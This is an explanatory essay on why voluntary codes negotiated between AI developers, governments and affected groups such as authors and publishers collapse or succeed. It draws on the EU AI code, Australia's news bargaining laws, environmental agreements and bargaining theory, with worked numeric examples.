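# Why Negotiated Codes Between AI Developers and Affected Groups Collapse or Succeed

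## What a negotiated code is and how to tell whether it succeeded

A negotiated code is a set of commitments that companies and outside parties work out in talks. Companies join it voluntarily, even when a law backs it. In disputes over AI, the outside parties are usually a government and an affected group, meaning people or organisations who bear the effects of an AI system without controlling it. Affected groups include authors whose books were used to train a model, performers whose voices a model can imitate, and people depicted in fake videos. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of global AI policy rests on such voluntary promises. Since 2023, the White House, the G7 and the Canadian government have sought them.

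Negotiated codes are much older than the AI industry. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, reported 312 negotiated agreements on pollution, waste and energy, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. They sorted voluntary approaches by who writes the terms. In a unilateral commitment, firms write their own. In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the terms and each firm decides whether to accept them. In a negotiated agreement, industry and the public authority write the terms together, and the authority generally promises not to legislate unless industry misses the target.

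AI codes fit this classification badly. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and companies could then sign all of it, sign part of it or stay out, so it looks more like a public voluntary scheme. It still counts as a negotiated code under the wider definition because companies and affected groups argued over the terms before they were final. AI talks also tend to have more parties. The environmental agreements were contracts between industry and the state, whereas authors and publishers expect to take part directly in talks about copyright.

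### How a code differs from its neighbours

A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. A negotiated code can come close to being law. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which governs codes for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products), the European Commission may approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. The Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. Signatories, the companies that have formally committed to the code, must meet the Act's duties like other companies within its scope, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first signatories were named. Signing gives them an easier way to prove that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the benefit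 as less administrative work and more legal certainty.

Denmark ran a similar arrangement in the 1990s with financial incentives. Energy-intensive firms that joined a voluntary scheme on carbon emissions paid a reduced carbon tax, while those that didn't join paid the full rate. A firm that broke its commitments had to pay back what it had saved.

A company's own policy, such as a published statement of how it tests its models, is not a negotiated code, because the company can rewrite it without asking anybody. A technical standard describes how to do something, such as attach a record of origin to a photograph, but doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Several codes include a promise to use a standard. A private licence is a contract between one owner and one user, usually for money, and either can sue the other for breaking it. Codes set terms for a whole sector and usually can't be enforced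 in court, though this varies by country. In one sample of environmental agreements that Börkey and Lévêque cite, 90 per cent of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2 per cent of the German ones. The Dutch government made them binding by following each sector-wide declaration with a contract for every firm that joined.

### Who bargains, and with what

Developers can offer or withhold payment, disclosure, labels on what their models produce, and restraint in what they collect. Disclosure matters because without it affected groups do not know what they are owed. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey of artists for the UK government's impact assessment in which 22 per cent said that developers had used their work for training and another 63 per cent were unsure.

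Affected groups have very unequal bargaining power. A publisher owns an archive that a developer may want in clean, well-organised form, and it can afford to sue. A union of actors can stop work. A freelance illustrator has a small catalogue and no legal budget, and a private person depicted in a deepfake usually has nothing a developer needs. But every affected group can give or refuse its public approval, which has some value to a company or minister who wants the dispute to end.

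The convener is the body that calls the talks, chooses who takes part and decides what happens to the result. It can offer companies recognition or lighter treatment, and a government can also threaten to legislate. *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) told the parties that the UK government expected them to join voluntarily and that "legislation could be considered" if they failed to agree. Conveners are rarely neutral. The same guidance said the code aimed to make licences for data mining more available and support the UK's ambition to lead the world in AI research, alongside protections for rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyright or related rights. A convener also gives participants unequal roles. Article 56 allows the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to invite all providers of such models to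 take part in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations and other stakeholders "may support the process".

### Four cases

On 5 June 2023, the UK's Intellectual Property Office opened talks between rightsholders and AI developers on a copyright code. On 6 February 2024, ministers conceded in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the participants would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code.

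Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI with input from more than 1,000 contributors, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code was published on 10 July 2025. A coalition of rightsholder organisations rejected it on 30 July, and about 26 companies had signed it by 1 August.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, publishes an open standard for recording where a piece of media came from and how it changed. By February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, although use remains uneven across the media people see.

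Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a forum where companies, researchers and campaigners discuss good practice. It has grown to more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries, but it has no sanctions for partners that disregard its advice.

### Four tests of success

Depending on what a code is supposed to achieve, success could reasonably mean that the parties agree on a text, that companies sign it, that the signatories follow it, or that the affected group accepts it. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a code will pass the others.

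Agreement is the easiest to observe, and the British talks failed to reach it. But parties can also agree by keeping the text vague. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments the White House secured in 2023 often did not make clear what a company had to do to satisfy them. The British ministers' phrase was "effective voluntary code". The parties may well have been able to agree on a weaker text, but they could not produce one that ministers considered effective.

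The number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely a code has been accepted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU code and Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The reach of the copyright chapter therefore depends on which companies accepted that chapter and how much of the market they hold. When Dutch officials negotiated with the chemical industry in the early 1990s, they refused to sign any agreement that covered less than half the industry, and 114 of 125 firms eventually joined.

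Compliance is much harder to establish. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt for AI, using the White House commitments, which 16 companies had joined by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the original text, and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. They made 480 judgements in all, on evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

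A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. The company may still have kept its word, and on security it has decent reasons to keep quiet. Actual compliance could therefore be higher than the scores show, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies. The EU code has a similar gap in at least one place. Signatories promise not to circumvent technical barriers that keep crawlers away from protected works, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* finds no independent way to check that they keep this promise.

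Even perfect compliance would not show that the code changed anything. German industry's climate commitments of the 1990s required energy efficiency to improve by an average of 1.2 per cent a year from 1987 to 2005, but it had improved by 1.8 per cent a year between 1970 and 1993, according to figures that Börkey and Lévêque cite. Industry could have met this target while improving more slowly than before. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a later review with new case studies, concluded that the environmental effectiveness of such schemes is often questionable.

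A fair test of a code would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after signing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, compared the EU code's signatories with non-signatories, but its scores came too early to show whether the code worked. The researchers judged that the policy had so far had minimal impact on transparency, but the code had appeared halfway through the scoring and the Act's penalties were not yet in force. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

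Whether affected groups accept a code is the test that official accounts most easily leave out. The EU code had a finished text and the support of most of the leading American developers. But on 30 July 2025, forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which called the code and its companion documents "a missed opportunity" and complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. An affected group seldom has a single opinion, however. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, had pressed for measures that help people detect AI-generated media, and its response has a much warmer title, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice: Progress Made, But the Real Test Lies Ahead* (2025).

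A group's public statements about a code are also part of a continuing negotiation. A group that still hopes for a stronger law has reason to denounce a code it could accept, and a weak group may welcome a bad one because it expects nothing better. Whether the group keeps suing and lobbying or begins to rely on the code is better evidence than its press release.

### Outside options and the bargaining range

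An outside option is what a party gets if it leaves the talks. It might sue, strike, lobby for a law or carry on as before. Rowe's MIT teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation* defines a party's reservation point as the terms at which its best alternative becomes preferable to continuing. The bargaining range lies between the parties' reservation points. With more than two parties, it is the set of deals that every party whose consent is needed prefers to its outside option.

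Suppose that a developer would pay up to $40 million for access to an archive, and that the publishers who own it would accept as little as $25 million. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off than no deal. At $30 million, the publishers get $5 million more than their minimum and the developer pays $10 million less than its maximum. They may still haggle for months over how to divide the $15 million difference, and may even fail to agree.

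Now suppose the publishers expect 45 from a court, perhaps because they see an even chance of winning 100 and expect to spend 5 on lawyers (0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45). They will refuse anything below 45 and the developer will refuse anything above 40, so the range is empty. Better manners or a more skilful chair won't produce an agreement unless one side's reservation point moves.

The developer's ceiling of 40 depends on its belief that it is more likely to win in court than the publishers think it is. If it shared the publishers' forecast and had the same legal costs, it would expect a lawsuit to cost it 0.5 × 100 + 5 = 55 and would rather settle at 50. The prospect of a trial eliminates the settlement range here only because the two forecasts differ.

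Rowe recommends adding terms besides price that the parties value differently. For example, a developer might be able to supply, at little expense, usage records that publishers badly want. Publishers who would have rejected a price of 40 alone could then accept 40 plus the records.

Once a third party comes in, whether a deal is possible can depend on whose consent is needed. Suppose illustrators whose pictures are in the archive want no training on them at any price. If the deal requires their signature, the range is empty again. If the convener can go ahead without them, the developer and the publishers will settle and the illustrators will denounce the result. The EU code was closer to the second arrangement, since model providers sign it and rightsholders had no veto.

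### Five explanations

There are five explanations, some of them competing, for why some talks produce a working code and others do not. The first is that companies agree when they believe a government will otherwise impose rules they would like less. The second is that talks fail when one side expects more from a court, a strike, a legislature or delay than from any deal on offer, especially if the two sides forecast the law differently. The third is that hidden information causes failure, because an affected group that cannot see what a model was trained on can neither judge what a deal is worth nor check that the developer is keeping it. The fourth is that the result depends on how the talks are designed: whom the convener invites, who drafts the text and what happens if the deadline passes. The last is an objection to seeking agreement at all, since a code between unequal parties may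 do little more than delay a law that would have served the affected group better.

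## The view that a credible threat of regulation produces agreement

A regulatory threat is the prospect that a government will impose rules if the parties do not agree. A company facing one may sign a code it would otherwise have refused.

Political scientists describe such agreements as made in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means a government's power to command. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. But once an agreement had averted legislation, the threat weakened, and so did public control over the firms' conduct. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to their different market incentives. An industry that can make money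 from recycling has a reason to continue after the threat of legislation weakens.

The theory explains why companies that have ignored complaints for years may start negotiating when legislators introduce a bill. It also explains how people with nothing to sell, such as those depicted in deepfakes, could win concessions from a developer. A legislature can act for them, and the developer may offer concessions to avoid that.

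### How the threat creates a bargaining range

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) is the standard economic treatment. In its model, a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they don't agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory cut, with a probability that both sides know. The firm will accept any voluntary cut that costs it no more than the law's expected cost, which is the cost of the law multiplied by its probability. The regulator will accept any cut that does at least as much good as the law would be expected to do.

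Both sides can gain because a voluntary agreement costs less to carry out. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) attributes the potential saving to greater flexibility for firms and lower administrative costs. How much the firm cuts pollution depends on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power. Under the 1998 paper's model, such agreements can be either good or bad for environmental protection.

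The same reasoning applies to an AI dispute if the affected group takes the regulator's place. Suppose a law would cost developers 16 and bring the affected group 14, in millions of dollars, with the other 2 spent on paperwork and administration. Parliament will pass it with probability *p* unless the two sides agree on a code, which here is just a payment from developers to the group. Developers expect the law to cost them 16*p*, so they will pay at most that much. The group expects to get 14*p* from the law, so it will accept no less.

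| Probability of the law | Least the group will accept | Most developers will pay | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 10.5 | 12 | 1.5 |

With no threat of regulation, the only possible settlement is a payment of zero. If the probability of regulation is 0.25, the parties can settle anywhere between 3.5 and 4. At 0.75 they can settle between 10.5 and 12, so the group's worst deal is more than twice as good as its best deal under the weaker threat. A stronger threat raises both limits. Developers will pay more because they have more to fear, and the group demands more because it gives up more by dropping its campaign.

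The range also widens as a law becomes more likely, because the parties are sharing the expected saving from avoiding the 2 that a law would waste. A wider range leaves room for the code's own running costs. If audits and record-keeping cost developers 1 on top of the payment, the most they will pay at a probability of 0.25 falls to 3, which is below the group's minimum of 3.5, so there is no deal. At 0.75 they can still pay up to 11, leaving a narrow range from 10.5 to 11. A weak threat can therefore fail to produce a code even when both sides believe it.

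### What the example assumes

The most fragile assumption is that both sides agree on *p*. If developers put the chance of a law at 0.5, they will pay up to 8. The group will refuse 8 as soon as it thinks the chance is above 0.57, since 14 × 0.57 is about 8. A disagreement of seven or eight percentage points about what a parliament will do is hardly unusual, and here it is enough to end the talks. (If the group is the more pessimistic side, the range gets wider.)

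The example also assumes that the code would avert the law. The parties can't promise this, because neither controls the legislature. Suppose a code would just cut the probability of a law from 0.75 to 0.5. Developers would then pay only for that reduction, so the range would be 3.5 to 4, the same as under a weak threat. Even a strong threat therefore does little to encourage agreement if the government won't say that an agreement would avert the law. When the UK government warned the parties to its copyright talks that it could consider legislation if the talks failed, it didn't say whether an agreement would rule legislation out.

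Developers are also separate parties, and because a law would bind all of them, each would like the others to pay for the code that prevents it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled this problem for an industry facing an emissions tax and found that some firms would still have an incentive to join. With the numbers above, if the law's cost is split equally among ten developers, each expects to lose 1.2 at a probability of 0.75. Nine of them can cover the group's minimum of 10.5 by paying about 1.17 each. If one of the nine left, the remaining eight would have to pay 1.31 each, which is more than they would expect the law to cost them, and the code would collapse. None of the nine therefore gains by leaving. The tenth developer pays nothing, which makes the code unfair but does not prevent it. The result is less secure when developers are less evenly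 matched or can't see what the others are doing.

Finally, developers must have no way to avoid the law. Suppose they could avoid it by giving up a line of business worth 5 to them. They would never lose more than 5, and the group would get no payment from the law. At a probability of 0.75, the range would then run from 0 to 3.75 instead of from 10.5 to 12. The Australian government was in roughly this position with Meta.

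### Australia's news code

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 was a statute, not a negotiated code, but it was meant to produce voluntary deals between platforms and news publishers. It did so almost entirely by threat.

The threat had two stages. First, the Treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would bring it under the code's duties. Before doing so, the Treasurer had to consider whether there was a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the platform and news businesses, and whether the platform had already made a significant contribution to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could therefore reduce its risk of designation by signing deals. Second, a designated platform would have to bargain over payment with any registered news business that asked. If bargaining and mediation failed, an arbitration panel would set the price by final-offer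 arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the panel normally has to pick one of them.

Final-offer arbitration, in which the panel must choose one side's figure, discourages extreme demands. Suppose the panel thinks that a publisher's news is worth 8 to a platform. If the publisher asks for 20 and the platform offers 2, the platform's figure is closer and the publisher gets 2. If the publisher asks for 12 instead, its figure is closer and it gets 12. An arbitrator who could choose any number might split the difference, which would reward the publisher for asking for 20. A platform that offers too little runs the same risk of losing, so both sides have a reason to settle near the figure they expect the panel to favour.

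The Treasurer never designated a platform, but Google and Meta still signed large deals. The terms were confidential, so Bucy (2026) could only estimate their value, at between A$200 million and A$250 million a year.

The threat was weakest in that the code covered platforms that carried news, and a platform could stop carrying it. Meta had already shown this in February 2021, when it removed news for Facebook's Australian users while the bill was before Parliament. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amendments, according to the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026). When Canada brought in a similar law in 2023, Meta responded by blocking news there, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*.

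In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The government could have designated the company, but Meta could have responded by dropping news again, leaving publishers without the money or the traffic. Meta no longer thought news was worth much to it, so the most it could lose from regulation had fallen, even though regulation had not obviously become less likely.

### A charge in place of a threat

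The government responded in December 2024 by announcing the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large platforms that refuse to make deals. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. The law came into force a week later and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*. It covers groups with a large social media or search service and more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. The press expects these to be Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. They must pay 2.75 per cent of that revenue, whether or not they carry news, unless they fund Australian journalism through deals. In the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, ministers presented the law as closing the loophole in the 2021 code.

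The law firm JWS's guide, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), explains how the deals reduce the charge. A platform must have new eligible spending with at least eight news groups. Each dollar it spends counts as A$1.50 against the charge, or A$2 if the recipient is a small or medium-sized business. No group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. A platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe A$27.5 million and could offset the full amount with about A$18.3 million in deals with larger publishers.

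If the platform signs no deals, its A$27.5 million goes into a fund for the news sector, so publishers together would receive more from a platform that refused than from one that settled. But publishers bargain one at a time. A large publisher that turns down A$1 million forces the platform to pay an extra A$1.5 million into the fund, which the publisher has to share with its competitors. It gains by refusing only if its share of the fund is above two thirds. Since the fund pays out largely according to how many journalists each business employs, almost any publisher should prefer the deal.

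Parliament passed the charge despite strong opposition. Gao's *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had called Australia's approach "foreign extortion" in April. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls for repeal and for American trade measures in response. It also records that the rate rose from 2.25 to 2.75 per cent as the proposal developed, though the government narrowed the revenue it applies to and made the offsets more generous. Companies threatened with regulation can turn to a foreign government, which may threaten the regulating country in return. If platforms expect Washington to force a repeal, they have less reason to sign long contracts now.

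Maguire (2026) gives a forecast yield of about A$300 million a year, more than the first code brought in. The results of the 2021 code are better evidence than a forecast, and on the whole they support the theory. Platforms paid under a threat that the government never carried out, and one of them stopped paying when it could easily avoid the threat. It is hard to say how much Google and Meta would have paid anyway, because there is no comparable country where publishers made the same demands without a law behind them.

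AI developers are mostly outside the new scheme. The definition of a search service excludes any service that solely or primarily uses large language models. JWS notes that a conventional search engine that uses one to summarise its results still counts. An Australian publisher seeking a deal with a chatbot company over training data therefore can't rely on the charge to make the company negotiate.

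### When the threat fades

The most common objection follows from Héritier and Eckert's second finding. A threat of regulation may get companies to sign a code, but the code has to work for years after the bill has been dropped and the minister has left the post. By then, companies that signed only to avoid a law have little reason to do what they promised.

The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, committing members to codes of practice on pollution and safety. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image. The programme had no outside verification at first and did not penalise members who fell short.

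King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used emissions that plants reported to the US government's Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. The data began before the programme and included chemical companies that never joined, so the study could compare members with non-members over time. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and by some measures they were slower. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

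Two problems in Lenox's later review help explain such a result. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from the respectability of membership, so a code may attract the wrong members (adverse selection). Once they have joined, they can let their standards slip without losing membership (moral hazard).

The study is a limited test of regulatory threat. Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. The programme was also a response to general distrust more than to a particular bill. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, finds that trade associations elsewhere also impose environmental codes in industries that the public thinks are unsafe or can't be trusted. The code might also have helped in ways that comparing members with non-members can't detect, for instance if non-members copied it. Lenox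 told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The industry replied in the same article that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

Defenders of the theory can accept all this and still argue that governments should maintain the threat. Denmark did so in the 1990s by making firms that broke their commitments repay their carbon tax savings. Australia's charge is due every year, so a platform that lets its deals lapse has to pay it. The EU AI Act keeps its penalties in force alongside the code for general-purpose AI. But each of these approaches requires a legislature to pass a law first, so governments lose much of the time and effort that a voluntary code was supposed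 to save.

### When a weak code forestalls a strong law

A more serious objection is that companies can change *p*. The worked example assumes that a code prevents the law only if the affected group consents, but in practice a legislature may drop a bill because the industry appears to have dealt with the problem, whether or not the group agrees.

Suppose the chance of a law is 0.75 and developers announce a code of their own that pays the group 2. The code impresses legislators, and the chance of a law falls to 0.25. The developers' expected loss falls from 12 to 6, with 2 coming from the code and 4 from the remaining risk of a law. The group's expected gain falls from 10.5 to 5.5, so it is worse off despite the payment.

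Campaigners who denounce a code that pays them may be trying to prevent exactly this, by stopping legislators from treating the matter as closed.

The usual reply is that the strong law would not have passed anyway. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a model in which governments turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. The agreements in this model are weak, but they do not displace anything better. By this reasoning, an affected group should accept a weak code when a strong law has no real chance of passing, but hold out when the chance is good. Because nobody can observe how likely a law was to pass when it did not, both sides of this argument can see the same weak code as confirming their view.

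The same difficulty makes the threat theory too easy to defend. Whenever talks fail, someone can say that the threat was not credible enough. Cases in which people judged the threat before they knew the result are therefore more useful. Meyer describes one in European intermodal transport, which moves goods in the same container by ship, rail and road. The European Commission threatened to legislate, and those involved found the threat very credible. Public bodies also had a fairly high degree of control over the private talks. The industry still failed to regulate itself in the way the theory predicts.

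A credible threat of regulation can fail to produce agreement if the law would hurt some companies much more than others. An AI developer that already licenses its training data would lose little from a law requiring licences, and might gain because the law would raise its rivals' costs. It has no reason to pay for a code that would prevent the law, and making the law more likely only makes it more willing to wait.

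## The view that outside options and rival forecasts of the law decide

When talks break down, a new law may follow, but publishers can also sue and developers can move their training to another country. According to the second explanation, these outside options and what each side expects from the courts decide whether the parties reach a code.

### How an outside option changes the price

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a formula for how two parties would divide the gains from a deal. Each party's gain is what it gets from the deal (*u*) minus what it would have without one (*d*). The parties choose the terms that make the product of their gains as large as possible:

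maximise (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

In the earlier example of the publishers' archive, the limits are 25 and 40 (in millions of dollars). A price of 30 gives gains of 5 and 10, whose product is 50. A price of 32.5 gives each side a gain of 7.5, and the product reaches its maximum of 56.25. When the parties bargain over money, the formula normally gives them equal gains.

Nash derived the formula from a few conditions, including that the parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both, and that parties in identical positions gain equally. He also assumed that the parties bargain with equal skill and know each other's preferences, which is rarely true of an author and an AI company.

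Economists often used a party's outside option as its *d*. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that this was naive, because an outside option affects the terms only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it. Suppose the archive is worth 25 to the publishers unlicensed, and a rival developer now makes a fixed offer for exclusive use of it.

| Rival's offer | Price if the parties split the gains above that offer | Price under the outside-option principle |
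|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 36 | 38 | 36 |

The publishers can't credibly threaten to give up 32.5 for 30, so the first developer can ignore the lower offer. They would leave for 36, but the first developer only has to match that figure to keep them. Binmore and his co-authors tested this principle on students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory. According to Wickelgren's *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (2004), it predicted the students' deals much better than splitting the difference did.

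Wickelgren separates outside options, which end the bargaining, from inside options, which a party enjoys while the bargaining continues. A trial that ends in judgment is an outside option, while an injunction is an inside option because it protects the party that holds it throughout the talks, so that party can wait. An AI developer that keeps training on disputed works during the talks also has a valuable inside option, although it may be running up damages. It has little reason to hurry, and Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the more patient party usually gets the better terms.

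Rational bargaining can produce results other than those the outside-option principle predicts. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea modelled a seller facing two buyers who value the same thing differently. The principle holds if everyone's strategy depends only on the current state of the bargaining. If strategies can also depend on what happened earlier, the seller may get anything from half the higher buyer's valuation to all of it, and the parties may delay agreement to their own detriment. A publisher with a poor rival offer might therefore still do well, but that isn't guaranteed.

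### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

For rightsholders, the main alternative to a code is usually going to court. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) gave the classic account of how courts affect settlements reached outside them. They studied divorce, where the available estimates suggested that couples contested fewer than 10 per cent of cases in court. The law still affected couples who settled, because what a court would order gave each spouse "bargaining chips".

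Suppose the law always gave mothers custody and fathers two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that left them worse off than that, but they could agree to change it, with the father paying more in return for more time with the child. Copyright works the same way when authors bargain with AI developers. If the law lets authors refuse to have their books used in training, they can sell permission. If it doesn't, they have to offer something else, such as clean copies or new writing.

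This shadow comes from existing law, whereas the "shadow of hierarchy" comes from a law that a government might pass. Mnookin and Kornhauser listed four other influences on the outcome: the parties' preferences, uncertainty and their attitudes to risk, the costs of negotiating and litigating, and strategic behaviour. They acknowledged that no theory of bargaining could confidently predict how changing the rules would change the deals.

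The law may also influence some negotiators more than others. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of divorced men and women, questions how much legal rules influence private negotiations. It proposes that their effect depends on how a claimant frames the claim, how lawyers take part and whether the claimant uses informational networks. If so, a favourable ruling would help a publisher with a legal department more than a novelist who has never consulted a lawyer.

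### When the two sides forecast the law differently

Suppose rightsholders have a claim that would bring them 100 if they won at trial, and a trial would cost each side 10. The rightsholders put their chance of winning at 70 per cent, and the developer puts it at 30 per cent. The rightsholders expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a trial, so they won't settle for less. The developer expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40, so it won't pay more. No deal is possible, even though settling would save the two sides 20 in trial costs.

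If both sides put the chance at 50 per cent, the rightsholders will accept 40 and the developer will pay up to 60. Any sum in between leaves both better off than a trial. They can settle because they agree about the odds, even though the result is as uncertain as it could be. Uncertainty can even help, since a party that dislikes risk will give up some money to avoid a trial. The parties fail to settle when each is too confident of winning.

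The bargaining range disappears when the gap between the forecasts, multiplied by the size of the claim, exceeds the two sides' combined trial costs. Here the limit is a gap of 20 percentage points. If the claim were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, a gap of just over two points would prevent a settlement. Legal costs also rise with the stakes, but probably not in proportion, so a dispute over a whole industry's training data should be harder to settle than one over a single archive.

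Large gaps between the two sides' forecasts are common. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) describes a survey in which American lawyers estimated their chance of reaching a minimum goal they set for a case. Those with more than ten years' experience gave an average of 63 per cent, but only 55 per cent succeeded. Confidence also predicted results poorly, as about half the lawyers succeeded at most levels of confidence. In an earlier experiment on final-offer arbitration, participants estimated, on average, a 68 per cent chance that the arbitrator would choose their own offer. If both sides to a lawsuit were that confident, their forecasts would be 36 points apart, well over the limit in the example.

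A developer that hears a publisher's lawyers put their chances at 70 per cent should presumably consider whether they know something it doesn't, and revise its own estimate. Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, accept the criticism that early models of litigation left out how each side allows for the other's equally valid estimate. But the survey of lawyers suggests that people don't allow for it enough, because the more confident lawyers did not win more often, as they should have if their confidence had reflected superior knowledge.

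Rules on legal costs also affect settlement. In most American litigation each side pays its own costs, but in England the loser usually pays for both. Under the English rule, rightsholders who put their chance of winning at 70 per cent would expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, and a developer who put it at 30 per cent would expect to lose 0.3 × 120 = 36. The gap is 28, compared with 20 under the American rule, because each side also expects the other to pay its lawyers. Vasserman and Yildiz find that the English rule leads to longer delays and more disagreement in their model. By this reasoning, the same difference of legal opinion is harder to settle in London than in most American states.

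### Why a clear ruling can restart talks

If a court's decision in a similar case makes the law clear, both sides will forecast the same result. If that decision clearly favours rightsholders, they would expect 100 − 10 = 90 from a trial and the developer would expect to lose 110, so the two sides could settle for any amount in between. In the Vasserman and Yildiz model, the parties settle as soon as decisive information arrives, whichever side it favours.

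After a clear win for developers, the rightsholders would lose money by suing, so the settlement in this model is zero. That ends the lawsuit but does not by itself produce a useful code. Talks could restart over things the developer still wants and can't get without the publishers' help, such as unpublished archives or a reliable supply of new material. The price would be lower, but the publishers would no longer be holding out for damages they weren't going to get.

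The prospect of a ruling has the opposite effect. With forecasts of 70 and 30 per cent, the rightsholders expect a ruling to be worth about 70 to them, and the developer expects it to cost about 30. Both will wait if the delay costs them less than the difference of 40. An important case heading to an appeal court can therefore stall talks for years, because each side expects the ruling to strengthen its position.

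*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyright works. The companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses depending on their purpose, the kind of work, how much the user takes and the effect on the market for the original. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi et al., 2026) contrasts two Californian rulings from 2025. One judge accepted Anthropic's training on books it had bought, but not its use of pirated copies. Another accepted Meta's training on pirated books, but warned that better evidence from the writers who sued could have changed the result.

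The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit decided against Ross, a legal research company that had used material derived from Westlaw's case summaries to build a search tool (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Its decision also does not bind the courts in California. But Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the court's analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Developers can cite the court's disclaimer and publishers can cite its reasoning, so their forecasts may be as far apart as they were before the ruling.

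### What developers can do without a deal

A developer that doubts its legal position in one country can train its models in another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed the United States, the EU, Japan, Israel and Singapore as places where the law may permit training on copyright works in certain circumstances. The EU's text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence, unless the use is commercial and the rightsholder has opted out.

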